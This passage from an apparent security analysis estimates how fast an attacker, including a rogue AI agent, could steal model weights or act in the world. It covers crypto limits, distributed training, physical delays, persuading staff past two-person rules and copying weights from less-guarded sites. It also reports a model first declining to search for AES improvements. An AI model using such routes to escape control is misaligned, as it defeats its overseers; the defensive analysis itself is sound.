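Rivest's assumption about the speed of a single squaring failed. He told MIT News that it had improved much more than he predicted. Nobody factored n or found a way to skip squarings. Clock speeds rose less than the forecast, which had chips reaching 10 GHz by 2012, but processors did more in each clock cycle and programmers wrote better arithmetic software. Peffers's chip gained further by working on many parts of each squaring at once, though it still had to do the squarings in order.

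By a rough calculation, physical limits guarantee only a little over an hour of the 35 years. The result of a squaring depends on about 2,000 bits, and a basic logic gate combines two signals into one, so a signal has to pass through at least 11 gates. At 5 picoseconds per gate, typical of fast silicon, a squaring takes at least 55 picoseconds and the whole puzzle at least 73 minutes. Nobody knows how to build a circuit anywhere near that fast. Even the 73-minute minimum assumes that there is no way to skip squarings.

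For some similar calculations, the assumption that the steps must happen in order has already failed. *Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions* (Biryukov et al., 2024) examines several newer designs that blockchain developers had proposed for enforcing a minimum delay. The designers had assumed that raising a number to a large power takes a certain number of multiplications in sequence, but the paper shows that computers working in parallel could finish sooner.

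A time-lock puzzle would also be an awkward way to protect something like model weights. If the developer keeps p and q to open the file quickly, a thief only has to steal those few hundred bytes. A developer who destroys them has to wait as long as the thief. The thief also solves the puzzle on their own machines, where the defenders can't interrupt. A time lock makes sense mainly for secrets that will have lost their value by the time it opens.

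### The energy needed to try every key

There is a physical argument that some keys are too long for anyone to find by trying them all. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Suppose that an attacker erases just one bit for each key tried. The search then takes at least this much energy:

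| Key length | Number of keys | Minimum energy | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 9.8 × 10¹⁷ joules | Three days of the world's electricity |
| 256 bits | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ joules | The lifetime output of nearly 3 trillion Suns |

The figure for 128 bits is surprisingly small, but it rests on the very generous assumption that testing a key erases only one bit. Testing a key takes thousands of operations, and if each test erased 10,000 bits, the search would need about 90 years of the world's electricity. Current hardware is also far from Landauer's limit. A good Bitcoin mining machine uses about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ joules for each attempt at a mining puzzle, and 2¹²⁸ attempts at that energy would need 47 million years of the world's electricity. A 128-bit key is therefore safe from exhaustive search for the foreseeable future, but mostly because of the current state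 of engineering.

Better engineering hardly helps against a 256-bit key. Trying every key on a computer running at 3 degrees above absolute zero, about as cold as deep space, would still take the lifetime energy output of some 27 billion Suns. Reversible computing could in theory avoid Landauer's minimum because it doesn't erase information, but the attacker would still have to try 10⁷⁷ keys in a reasonable time.

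The more serious limitation is that the argument applies only to an attacker who tries keys one by one. It multiplies the energy needed per key by the number of keys tried, and physics sets a minimum only for the energy. A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm would need only about 2⁶⁴ steps to search for a 128-bit key. The steps must run in sequence, so at a billionth of a second each they would still take 585 years on one machine. For a 256-bit key, the algorithm reduces the number of steps from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹²⁸, which removes nearly all of the 3 trillion Suns' worth of energy.

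Grover's algorithm works on any cipher, but a weakness in a particular cipher can save an attacker much more work, because it may let them rule out most keys without trying them. Physical limits on computation don't protect against this. The only evidence that a cipher has no such weakness is that capable people have looked for one and failed to find it.

### What AI systems found in cryptography during 2026

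AI systems now look for cryptographic weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes several attacks that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model developed. The most striking was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST, the US standards agency, was considering as protection against future quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. After about 60 hours of work, which cost roughly $100,000, the model found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had exploited.

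For HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge, the expected number of steps needed to recover the secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the attack took 3 hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 cores. If time is proportional to the number of steps, the same server would have needed about 28,000 years for 2⁶⁴ steps. The larger versions are also weaker than their designers thought, but remain impractical to attack. Birch writes in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026) that the designers confirmed the finding and withdrew HAWK from NIST's process.

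The other July results concern ciphers that scramble data in repeated rounds. Researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to judge how much margin the full cipher has:

| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 | 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack |
| LEA | 13 of 24 | Under an hour on a desktop computer, instead of 2⁸⁶ steps |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 | A practical attack, where earlier ones needed 2⁹⁰ decryptions |

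None of these attacks breaks the full cipher. The attack on AES, the most widely used of the three, also requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which could never happen. As far as anyone has disclosed, AES remains safe for encrypting stored weights.

In the first runs, the model responded that nobody could improve on existing AES attacks and did little to search for an improvement. It found the attack only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for new ideas. Someone who had stopped after the first runs would have wrongly concluded from the negative results that AI could do nothing against AES.

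Less famous schemes have fared worse. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to find failures in eight published designs. One was a digital sealed envelope that could be opened to show any message, and another was a voting protocol that failed to stop voters from proving how they had voted. In each case, the flaw was in the design, and the underlying mathematical problem remained hard. *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes tests in which models found a way to recover keys from the cipher SpoC and an error in the security proof of another scheme, KINDI.

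On 30 November, Anthropic reported that an internal version of Claude had found a new quantum attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's new lattice-based standards for resisting quantum computers. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps even at the lowest security level. According to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), by a panel of outside cryptographers, this is vastly more than the best earlier attacks need. The attack matters because it shows that making the schemes larger would increase their security against quantum computers much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. CIRG expects others to improve the attack but doesn't know whether they can make it practical.

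Two days later, the US government disclosed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses, which are in the underlying mathematics, while testing unreleased models. The companies say the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, pose no immediate threat to the public and are unrelated to the lattice results. They have not named the schemes or published their methods.

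Outsiders trying to identify the schemes involved mainly suspect elliptic curves with 256-bit keys, which protect a large share of web traffic and messaging. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes from guidance issued by the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, that these curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He thinks RSA and the larger curve P-384 might still serve as a stopgap. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, relays the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's claim that a reliable source told him P-256, the most common of these curves in official use, was broken.

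This evidence all supports the same conclusion, but it is indirect. The NSA asked operators to look for several algorithms missing from its approved lists, including every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that the agency usually recommends only one algorithm of each type, so an omitted algorithm isn't necessarily insecure. There is less agreement about RSA. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which the government had briefed, advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, cites the Financial Times for the opposite. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the guidance suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a temporary measure, which would be odd advice if RSA had failed completely.

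Anthropic and OpenAI state that the weaknesses "have always existed". Any delay calculated from the best known attack was therefore an overestimate from the start, just as a floor calculated from known routes is only an upper bound on the true floor. An attacker may also have recorded encrypted traffic years ago and kept it until a method of reading it was found, and switching to a better cipher now does not protect those recordings.

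The discovery also matters for air-gapped facilities whose offices connect over encrypted lines. The draft SL5 standard requires two encryption devices on each line. If both rely on the same mathematics, a discovery like this one defeats them both, even though they come from different manufacturers. CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that an attacker would need two separate discoveries.

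### Training over slow links

Slow connections between chips can also delay the training of a new model. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, which usually exchange results after every step. Governments could therefore let a buyer have many chips but restrict how fast they communicate, which would allow small jobs and hinder large training runs. The same restriction might delay an AI agent that controlled scattered machines and tried to train a successor on them.

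The United States tried a version of this in its export controls of October 2022, which covered powerful chips only if they could also exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. NVIDIA responded with versions for China that had slower links, including the H800, which ran at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the original H100. The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, arranging the work so that the chips could calculate while data was in transit. By the time V3 appeared in December 2024, the US government had replaced the link-speed test with controls based on processing power.

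Researchers have also proposed building limits into the chips. The RAND working paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., 2024) describes a "fixed set", in which each chip would communicate at high speed only with a small group of chips chosen in advance, so a buyer could not combine several groups into a large cluster. The limit holds only if nobody can tamper with the chip, and it delays training only if training needs the fast links.

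Newer training methods need them much less. Douillard and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind introduced one called DiLoCo, which works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains by itself for several hundred steps.
3. Each site sends out the difference between its new weights and the ones it started with.
4. The sites average the differences, update the shared model and begin again.

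DiLoCo trained models on eight groups of chips that exchanged updates every 500 steps, and the models were as good as those trained by the usual method with 500 times the communication. They were small, with at most 400 million parameters. *Streaming DiLoCo* (2025), from the same team, sent the update in pieces while training continued and used only four bits for each number. Sarfi and colleagues (2025) cut communication further with SparseLoCo, in which each site sends only the largest 1 to 3% of the changes, at two bits each, and carries the rest over to the next exchange.

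The table applies these methods to a model with a trillion parameters, assuming each step takes ten seconds. The last row also includes 12 bits per value to record which parameter it belongs to.

| Method | Data per exchange | Steps between exchanges | Average rate for each site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange after every step, 16 bits | 2 TB | 1 | 1.6 Tbit/s |
| DiLoCo, 16 bits | 2 TB | 500 | 3.2 Gbit/s |
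| DiLoCo, 4 bits | 500 GB | 500 | 800 Mbit/s |
| Largest 1% of changes, 2 bits | 17.5 GB | 30 | 470 Mbit/s |

The required speed falls by a factor of about 3,400, to what a good office internet connection can carry. Nobody has yet shown that these methods work well for a model this large, but actual runs have been growing. Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-1, across three continents in late 2024. In 2025, Nous Research began training a 40-billion-parameter model over the internet. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its developers presented it in March 2026 as the largest such run so far.

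Training Covenant-72B took roughly 5 × 10²³ operations, about a seventh of what DeepSeek used for V3 more than a year earlier. So training over the internet still lags well behind training in a data centre. The gap probably comes more from how few chips the volunteers and small companies behind these projects can gather than from slow connections.

The size of each fast-linked group may be a firmer limit. In basic DiLoCo, every site must hold the whole model and the working data for training, which together usually take about 16 bytes per parameter. Eight chips with 80 GB of memory each can hold 640 GB, enough for about 40 billion parameters. A rule limiting groups to eight such chips would therefore restrict this method even if the links between groups were fast. Attackers could respond by storing numbers in fewer bits, moving some of the data to ordinary memory or splitting one model across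 several groups, so this limit also depends partly on what methods people invent.

Low-communication training is less useful for protecting a developer's own weights than the table might suggest. It makes training across several secure sites more practical, but an attacker could also use a 470 Mbit/s link between them to steal the uncompressed 2 TB model in nine and a half hours. Carrying updates on disks once a day avoids that link, but leaves 8,640 steps between deliveries, about 17 times the 500-step interval in the original DiLoCo experiments.

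## How long actions in the physical world take

Carrying a disk between two sites takes time because somebody has to drive it there, and software can't shorten the distance. Many goals involve similar steps, such as building a machine or testing a medicine, which require waiting for matter to move, grow, harden or cool. An attacker whose plan includes such steps has to wait too. Most plans have many steps, so the physical floor depends on which of them can happen at the same time.

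### The longest dependent chain

Suppose that a hospital wants a new scanner. The table separates each step's work, which speeds up with ability, from its waiting:

| Step | Has to follow | Work by a human team | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Design the room | | 20 days | 0 days |
| B. Pour a concrete slab and let it harden | A | 2 days | 28 days |
| C. Order the scanner and ship it by sea | | 5 days | 35 days |
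| D. Install the scanner and cool its magnet | B and C | 2 days | 7 days |
| E. Test it | D | 5 days | 2 days |

A step can start once the steps it depends on have finished. With f for its waiting, w for its work and k for ability,

finish = latest finish among the steps before it + f + w/k

For the human team, the scanner arrives on day 40 and the slab is ready on day 50, so installation ends on day 59 and testing on day 66. As k grows, the time spent working approaches zero and only the waiting time remains. In that limit, the slab is ready on day 28, the scanner arrives on day 35 and the project ends on day 44.

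The minimum duration is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. Extra workers, or a million copies of an AI agent, cannot bring it below 44 days, because the calculation already assumes that all independent steps run at the same time. Adding up all the waiting gives 72 days, which is too long because the slab hardens while the ship is at sea. Which chain is longest depends on the team's ability, since the slab delays the human team but a very able team waits for the ship. Engineers at DuPont and Remington Rand developed this kind of analysis, called the critical path method, in the late 1950s.

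The 44 days apply only to this plan. Others have much shorter chains:

| Plan | Longest chain of waiting | Physical floor |
|---|---|---|
| Ship the scanner, pour a slab | Shipping, installation, testing | 44 days |
| Fly the scanner in 3 days, pour a slab | Hardening, installation, testing | 37 days |
| Fly the scanner, have a ready-made slab delivered in 4 days | Delivery, installation, testing | 13 days |
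| Rent a scanner already installed in a trailer, a day's drive away | Driving, testing | 3 days |

None of these plans makes concrete harden faster. The ready-made slab also had to harden, but it did so before the project began. The floor for the goal is the time taken by the fastest chain of steps that reaches it, including chains nobody has thought of yet.

An intelligent attacker can get round a physical delay by shortening a step, removing it from the plan, or starting it before anyone is watching. The aeroplane shortens a step, and the trailer removes several. Starting early doesn't shorten the chain, but it leaves defenders less time. Ordering equipment and pouring concrete look like ordinary business, so defenders who became suspicious only when the installation began would have nine of the 44 days left.

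### What determines the length of a step

Some steps take a certain time because of physics or biology, and others because of how people organise their work. Many involve both:

| Process | Usual duration | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Signal through optical fibre, halfway round the world | 0.1 seconds | Speed of light in glass |
| Jet flight over the same distance | 22 hours, without stops | Aircraft speed |
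| Container ship from Shanghai to Rotterdam | About 5 weeks | Ship speed, fuel costs and port calls |
| Division of a yeast cell | 90 minutes | Biology |
| Division of a human cell in culture | About a day | Biology |
| Sterility test for an injected medicine | 14 days | Slow-growing microbes and a testing rule |
| Concrete reaching its design strength | 28 days | Chemistry and convention |
| Making an advanced computer chip | About 3 months | More than a thousand steps, with queues between them |
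| Building a chip factory | 2 to 4 years | Construction, machine orders and permits |

Only the first row is close to a law of nature, since intelligence can't make light go faster. The other figures describe current equipment and methods. For example, engineers conventionally test concrete's strength at 28 days, but factories that warm concrete parts with steam can often lift them out of the mould the next morning.

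How much an attacker gains by reducing the quantity involved depends on the process. Halving a file halves the time it takes to copy, but growing cells behave differently. If they double every t_d, the time to grow from N₀ cells to N is

t = t_d × log₂(N/N₀)

A laboratory preparing a cell therapy might need to turn a million human cells into a billion, which takes about ten doublings, or ten days. Growing half as many would save only one day. Cooling time depends much more on size, because it is proportional to the square of the thickness. The glass disc for the five-metre telescope on Palomar Mountain took about ten months to cool in the 1930s, because faster cooling could have cracked it. A disc half as thick would have needed about a quarter of the time. Some later telescopes avoid the problem by combining dozens of small, thin mirrors.

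Delays that come from custom are much weaker limits. A 40-hour task takes a week in an office that works eight hours a day, but less than two days if people work in shifts around the clock. A parcel that reaches a depot at five on Friday afternoon may sit there for 64 hours, unless the sender pays a courier. Companies can even buy a faster official review. The US drug regulator aims to decide on an ordinary application in ten months and on a priority one in six. Companies can earn vouchers for the faster review by developing drugs for certain neglected diseases, and may sell them. One sold for $350 million in 2015.

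An attacker can also ignore an approval. Like the wait for a weekly backup, waits for permits, office hours and timetables don't belong in the physical floor, even though they account for much of the time large projects take.

### How many rounds of experiment

A project in science or engineering often needs several rounds of experiment, each building on the results of the last. If there are n rounds and each takes at least L, then

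F = n × L

Biology and equipment determine L, but n depends on how much the experimenter learns from each round. Much of the disagreement over how far intelligence can speed up physical work is about n.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives one of the best-known arguments that the floor is substantial. Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, asks what becomes scarce once intelligence is plentiful, and lists five factors:

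- the speed of the outside world, such as how fast cells and animals grow;
- the need for data, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them;
- intrinsic complexity, which makes some systems impossible to predict far ahead;
- constraints from humans, such as laws and habits;
- the laws of physics.

Complexity matters because it limits prediction, and an attacker who could predict the result of an experiment would not have to run it. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only about ten days.

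Amodei expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because experiments take time and researchers must repeat them some minimum number of times. However, he thinks many projects could run in parallel, and that AI would gradually find ways around other limits, for example by developing cell cultures that replace animal experiments. He also points out that some past delays had nothing to do with experiments. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

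COVID vaccines show how little of a project's time design may take. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and the US regulator authorised it eleven months later. Amodei puts the approval time for vaccines of this type at nine months and argues that it should have been about two. In Moderna's main trial, volunteers got two doses 28 days apart, and the main analysis counted infections starting 14 days after the second dose. Those 42 days would take up most of Amodei's two months. A faster trial would have to start counting earlier or use a different measure of protection.

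The size of a trial also depends on how well the treatment works. To detect an average benefit δ against random variation σ, researchers need a number of patients roughly proportional to (σ/δ)². A drug with ten times the benefit needs about a hundredth as many patients. This is why Amodei attributes much of the slowness of drug trials to drugs that barely work. Better drug design can therefore shorten the trials that follow, even though it doesn't change how fast a patient responds.

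Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the outside world to slow AI down much more. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other board games by playing against itself. Both improved through repeated practice and correction, but AlphaZero needed hours while the cars took more than two decades, because developers could not safely put many more of them on the road until they drove better. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever AI has to learn from experiments on people or organisations. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that an AI system can't remove limits outside itself by improving its own design.

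This is a strong argument about how fast companies and hospitals will adopt AI, but a much weaker one for a floor on breach time, because an external limit need not be physical. If learning to drive takes a billion miles of practice, a thousand cars averaging 30 miles an hour day and night would need nearly four years, but 100,000 cars would need two weeks. The developers' unwillingness to risk crashes accounts for most of the difference, and an attacker may not share it. Amodei's fourth factor has the same weakness, since he assumes an AI that respects laws and avoids harming people.

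Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, even a very capable attacker may have trouble persuading guards and officials to let it past. But an attacker can remove many delays by paying for overtime or faster delivery, and accepting that money is usually in the recipient's interest.

### Learning more from each experiment

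The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people greatly overestimate n. *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) imagines a human civilisation in which geniuses are common, and which receives a message from outside its universe at about one bit per second. After a month and a half, the humans have about four million bits, which their scientists study for ten years until the next batch comes. They eventually work out the physics of the senders' world and deceive the senders, who think far more slowly. The contact lasts three days for the senders and half a billion years for the humans.

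Yudkowsky accepts that there is a theoretical limit to what can be learned from data, since one bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. But he thinks this limit is far above what human scientists achieve. He suggests that an ideal reasoner watching video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity by the third frame. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that a sufficiently capable system would need much less evidence than people do, and that any moderately fast means of influencing the world would be enough for it to become independent of human infrastructure. He warns against assuming that events will naturally happen slowly enough for people to react.

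A problem from quality control shows how the information limit can permit a much shorter chain. Suppose that one of 1,000 batches of an ingredient is contaminated, and that each test takes 14 days. Finding the bad batch takes at least ten yes-or-no results, because nine can distinguish only 2⁹ = 512 cases. A technician who tests half of the batches together, then half of the remaining suspects and so on, needs ten rounds, or 140 days. But there is a faster way:

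1. Number the batches from 1 to 1,000 and write each number in binary, using ten digits.
2. Make ten mixtures. The first contains a sample of every batch whose first digit is 1, the second a sample of every batch whose second digit is 1, and so on.
3. Test all ten mixtures at once.
4. Write 1 for each contaminated mixture and 0 for each clean one. The result is the number of the bad batch.

The better plan takes 14 days instead of 140 because it reduces n, the number of rounds, from ten to one. It needs no more information, but it cannot reduce L, the time each round takes. It works only because the technician can list all the possibilities in advance. When the first result may raise a question nobody could have foreseen, some rounds have to wait for others.

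The history of general relativity suggests that intelligence can speed up some discoveries, but that some observations can't be hurried. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not quite match Newton's theory, but Einstein did not explain the difference until 1915. A better physicist could in principle have explained it decades earlier without any new experiment. But the 1919 test of the theory measured how the Sun bends starlight, and astronomers had to wait for a solar eclipse to do it. A critic in the discussion of *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity* (2023) objects to Yudkowsky's example of a falling apple because Newton's law is much simpler to write down and explains the fall just as well. Yudkowsky allows that Newton's theory might remain the favourite, and notes that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. An observer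 of any intelligence needs data on which two theories disagree to choose between them.

The story also relies on the humans thinking about 60 billion times as fast as the senders, which gives them half a billion years of thought in three days. Amodei expects powerful AI to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, which would turn three days into ten months of thought at most. Running more copies would let the AI explore more ideas at once, but would not speed up a single line of reasoning. The humans in the story also need the senders' world to carry out physical tasks for them, and Yudkowsky simply assumes these tasks fit into the three days.

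Even so, his argument shows why a defender shouldn't base a floor on the number of experiments human researchers would need. A commenter in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* raises a similar objection to Amodei's essay, asking how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of his bottlenecks. A measured L is fairly good evidence for a delay of one round. To guarantee ten rounds, somebody would have to prove that no plan can succeed with fewer, and such proofs are rare outside simple puzzles.

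### What automated laboratories have achieved

One experiment connected an AI model directly to a laboratory, which gives some evidence of how much of the time is really waiting. Smith, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, combined OpenAI's GPT-5 with a robotic laboratory belonging to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted a cheaper recipe for making a fluorescent protein that researchers often use as a test case. The method uses the machinery from inside cells without growing living ones. Each round worked as follows:

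1. GPT-5 designed a set of mixtures, and software checked that the robots could make them.
2. The robots mixed the ingredients on plastic plates with 384 small wells.
3. The mixtures incubated for about 20 hours, and an instrument measured how much protein they had produced.
4. GPT-5 analysed the results and designed the next set.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the cost of the ingredients fell to $422 per gram of protein after six rounds of experiments in six months, 40% below the previous record of $698. The new record took three rounds and two months after GPT-5 got access to a computer, the web and relevant papers.

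Six incubations of 20 hours add up to five days, less than 3% of the six months. The rest went to preparing materials, running the robots, fixing problems and waiting between rounds. People still prepared the materials and loaded them into the machines. Ginkgo's staff also reformulated some ingredients after GPT-5 identified that identical mixtures were giving very different results. They had to buy the extra ingredients that GPT-5 specified, and could not find a commercial supplier for most of the enzymes it suggested.

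The project took six months even with the thinking and much of the handling automated, but the minimum set by incubation was only about a thirty-sixth of that. Better planning, a full stockroom and more reliable robots could remove much of the remainder without making any reaction faster, so six months is far too high an estimate of the physical floor.

The robots had already removed most of the delay from running experiments one at a time. Smith and colleagues count 480 plates, while OpenAI reports 580. Incubating 480 plates one after another would take 400 days.

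The results are less informative about whether intelligence reduces the number of rounds. GPT-5 proposed several useful ingredients before it saw the paper describing the previous record, which suggests that knowledge can replace some experiments. But the project tested around 30,000 mixtures to improve one well-studied process, and the researchers introduced better DNA and cell extract at the same time as the new tools. A newer model might need fewer attempts, but the results of this experiment are far from what Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner would achieve.

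### How fast an AI-run industry could double

Some goals require large-scale production. An AI agent that wanted to do without human-run industry, for example, would need its own mines, power stations and factories. The time this takes depends mainly on how fast such an economy can copy itself.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates the fastest rate at which all industries could grow together if robots and computer chips replaced human workers. The estimate uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as how much electricity and ore it takes to make aluminium, and how much aluminium it takes to make aircraft. In this model, output doubles about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time.

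A simplified model shows how construction time affects the result. Let a be the amount of new equipment that each unit of existing equipment produces per year, and τ the delay before new equipment starts working. The equipment coming into use now is what a smaller economy made τ years ago, so the growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gτ)

With no delay and a = 0.69, output doubles every year. A one-year delay lengthens the doubling time to about 19 months, not two years, because existing factories keep producing while new ones are being built.

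Binder assumes that AI can do all the relevant human work, which he says current systems are not close to doing. He keeps the production methods of 2017, allows no new technology, and assumes that nearly all output goes into further growth. If half went to consumers, doubling would take 20 months. Starting from today's economy would be slower still, because few of the necessary robots exist. He expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, and another two to double again.

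Present growth in robotics is well below these rates. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average, though this varies widely by type. The supply of high-precision gears currently limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times present output, and production can't rise much above its trend until new factories open. Epoch AI expects the gear limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analysis shows such fast growth is possible but does very little to establish how likely it is.

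A thousandfold expansion takes ten doublings, or ten years if the number of factories doubles every year. Starting with twice as many factories saves only one year, just as starting with a larger cell culture saves little time. Large-scale growth also needs land, power lines and construction sites, so it is hard to start unnoticed, although people who see it may mistake it for ordinary business.

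But one year is not a physical minimum. A yeast cell copies itself in 90 minutes from sugar and a few other nutrients, so the laws of physics allow self-copying machinery thousands of times faster than Binder's factories. Nobody knows how to build an industrial economy that works this way, and finding out would probably take many rounds of experiment. The delay therefore depends on what technology exists, and Binder expects his assumption of fixed technology to fail within a few doublings. An attacker could also buy or take over existing factories, which would remove the need for most of the growth.

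### Harm done through computers

An attack carried out entirely through computers has almost no floor of this kind. A command crosses half the world in a tenth of a second, and deleting a file or sending a payment doesn't require waiting for anything to grow or harden. In January 2003, a malicious program called Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. It spread without any intelligence directing it, and in the first minute the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds.

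Where physical processes impose no delay, people sometimes add one. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs, and under the present rules, a 7% fall in the main share index during most of the trading day stops trading for 15 minutes. The pause gives people time to find out what is happening, but only if the attacker cannot change the software that enforces it.

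## Routes that avoid the limit

An attacker who cannot change a limit may still avoid it, for example by doing the harm inside the data centre, winning over its staff or going to another copy of the data. Somebody else may also raise the limit for the attacker.

### Harm without copying anything out

An intruder who controls a developer's servers can use the model on those servers, and the upload limit that Redwood Research proposes would not prevent this. Greenblatt guesses that a developer could make it hard to hide such use indefinitely. He mentions some ideas for making it harder to run a model without monitoring, but does not find them very compelling.

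The cap barely matters on this route because finished work fits in small files. A large computer program may take up only a few megabytes, which can be sent in a few seconds at 10 Mbit/s. An intruder who diverts 1% of the capacity of a service that generates a trillion tokens a day gets 10 billion tokens of work a day. Sabotage like Stuxnet's doesn't need to send any data out.

However, the operator can end this kind of misuse by shutting down the machines, whereas nobody can switch off a stolen copy. The damage therefore depends on how long the intruder stays unnoticed. It could still be severe at a company close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues point out that a growing share of a model's value at such a company comes from the work it does internally.

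A limit on computing would at least restrict a step that this route needs. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) suggest chips that run only while they receive a steady supply of cryptographic tokens. If each token allowed an hour of computing, the machines would stop within an hour of the last delivery. But the scheme limits only the total amount of computing. An intruder's work would run on the same chips as the customers' work, using tokens that the operator had already supplied.

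### Persuading and recruiting people

Guards, searches and two-person rules depend on people. Tegmark and Omohundro think AI systems will probably be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, though they offer no measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be much better at manipulation than trained humans.

In one of several experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues in 2025 had 1,242 people take a quiz for money while a chat partner tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. Participants followed the AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 68% of the time and human partners, who earned a bonus for succeeding, about 60%. Following bad advice cost them money, so this is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But the human persuaders were ordinary participants, not trained persuaders.

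Two other 2025 studies suggest what makes an AI more persuasive. Francesco Salvi and colleagues set up online debates among 900 people. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than humans in 64% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those details, it had no clear advantage. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in conversations about politics. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

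These experiments probably overstate how easily anyone could win over a guard, because none of them asked an employee to break a rule and risk dismissal or prison. They also used models that are now well out of date, so they probably understate how persuasive current AI can be.

A simple model shows how much depends on this skill. Suppose that an attacker approaches employees one at a time. Each agrees to help with probability p, reports the approach with probability q, and otherwise ignores it. The chance of finding a helper before anyone reports the attempt is

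p / (p + q)

If 1% of people agree and 20% report it, the attacker succeeds about 5% of the time. If a more persuasive attacker gets 5% to agree and only 5% report it, the chance rises to 50%. Requiring two people to agree squares these chances, to about 0.2% and 25%.

The two-person rule therefore helps a lot against a clumsy attacker and much less against a persuasive one. The squared figures assume the employees decide independently, but the first helper could vouch for the request to the second. An AI agent that runs many copies of itself could also approach everyone at once, before the first report had any effect.

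### Other copies and partner systems

A developer usually has more than one copy of its weights. There may be copies for training, testing, backup and customer service, as well as versions saved during training that are nearly as good as the final one. Partners such as cloud companies may hold others. The floor for stealing the model is the lowest floor among all these places. For a hypothetical developer with the 2 TB model, they might look like this:

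| Where the copy is | Size | Fastest connection | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service site | 2 TB | 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days |
| Backup server | 2 TB | 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours |
| Partner's cloud, at 4 bits per parameter | 500 GB | 1 Gbit/s | 67 minutes |
| Training site | 2 TB | 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes |

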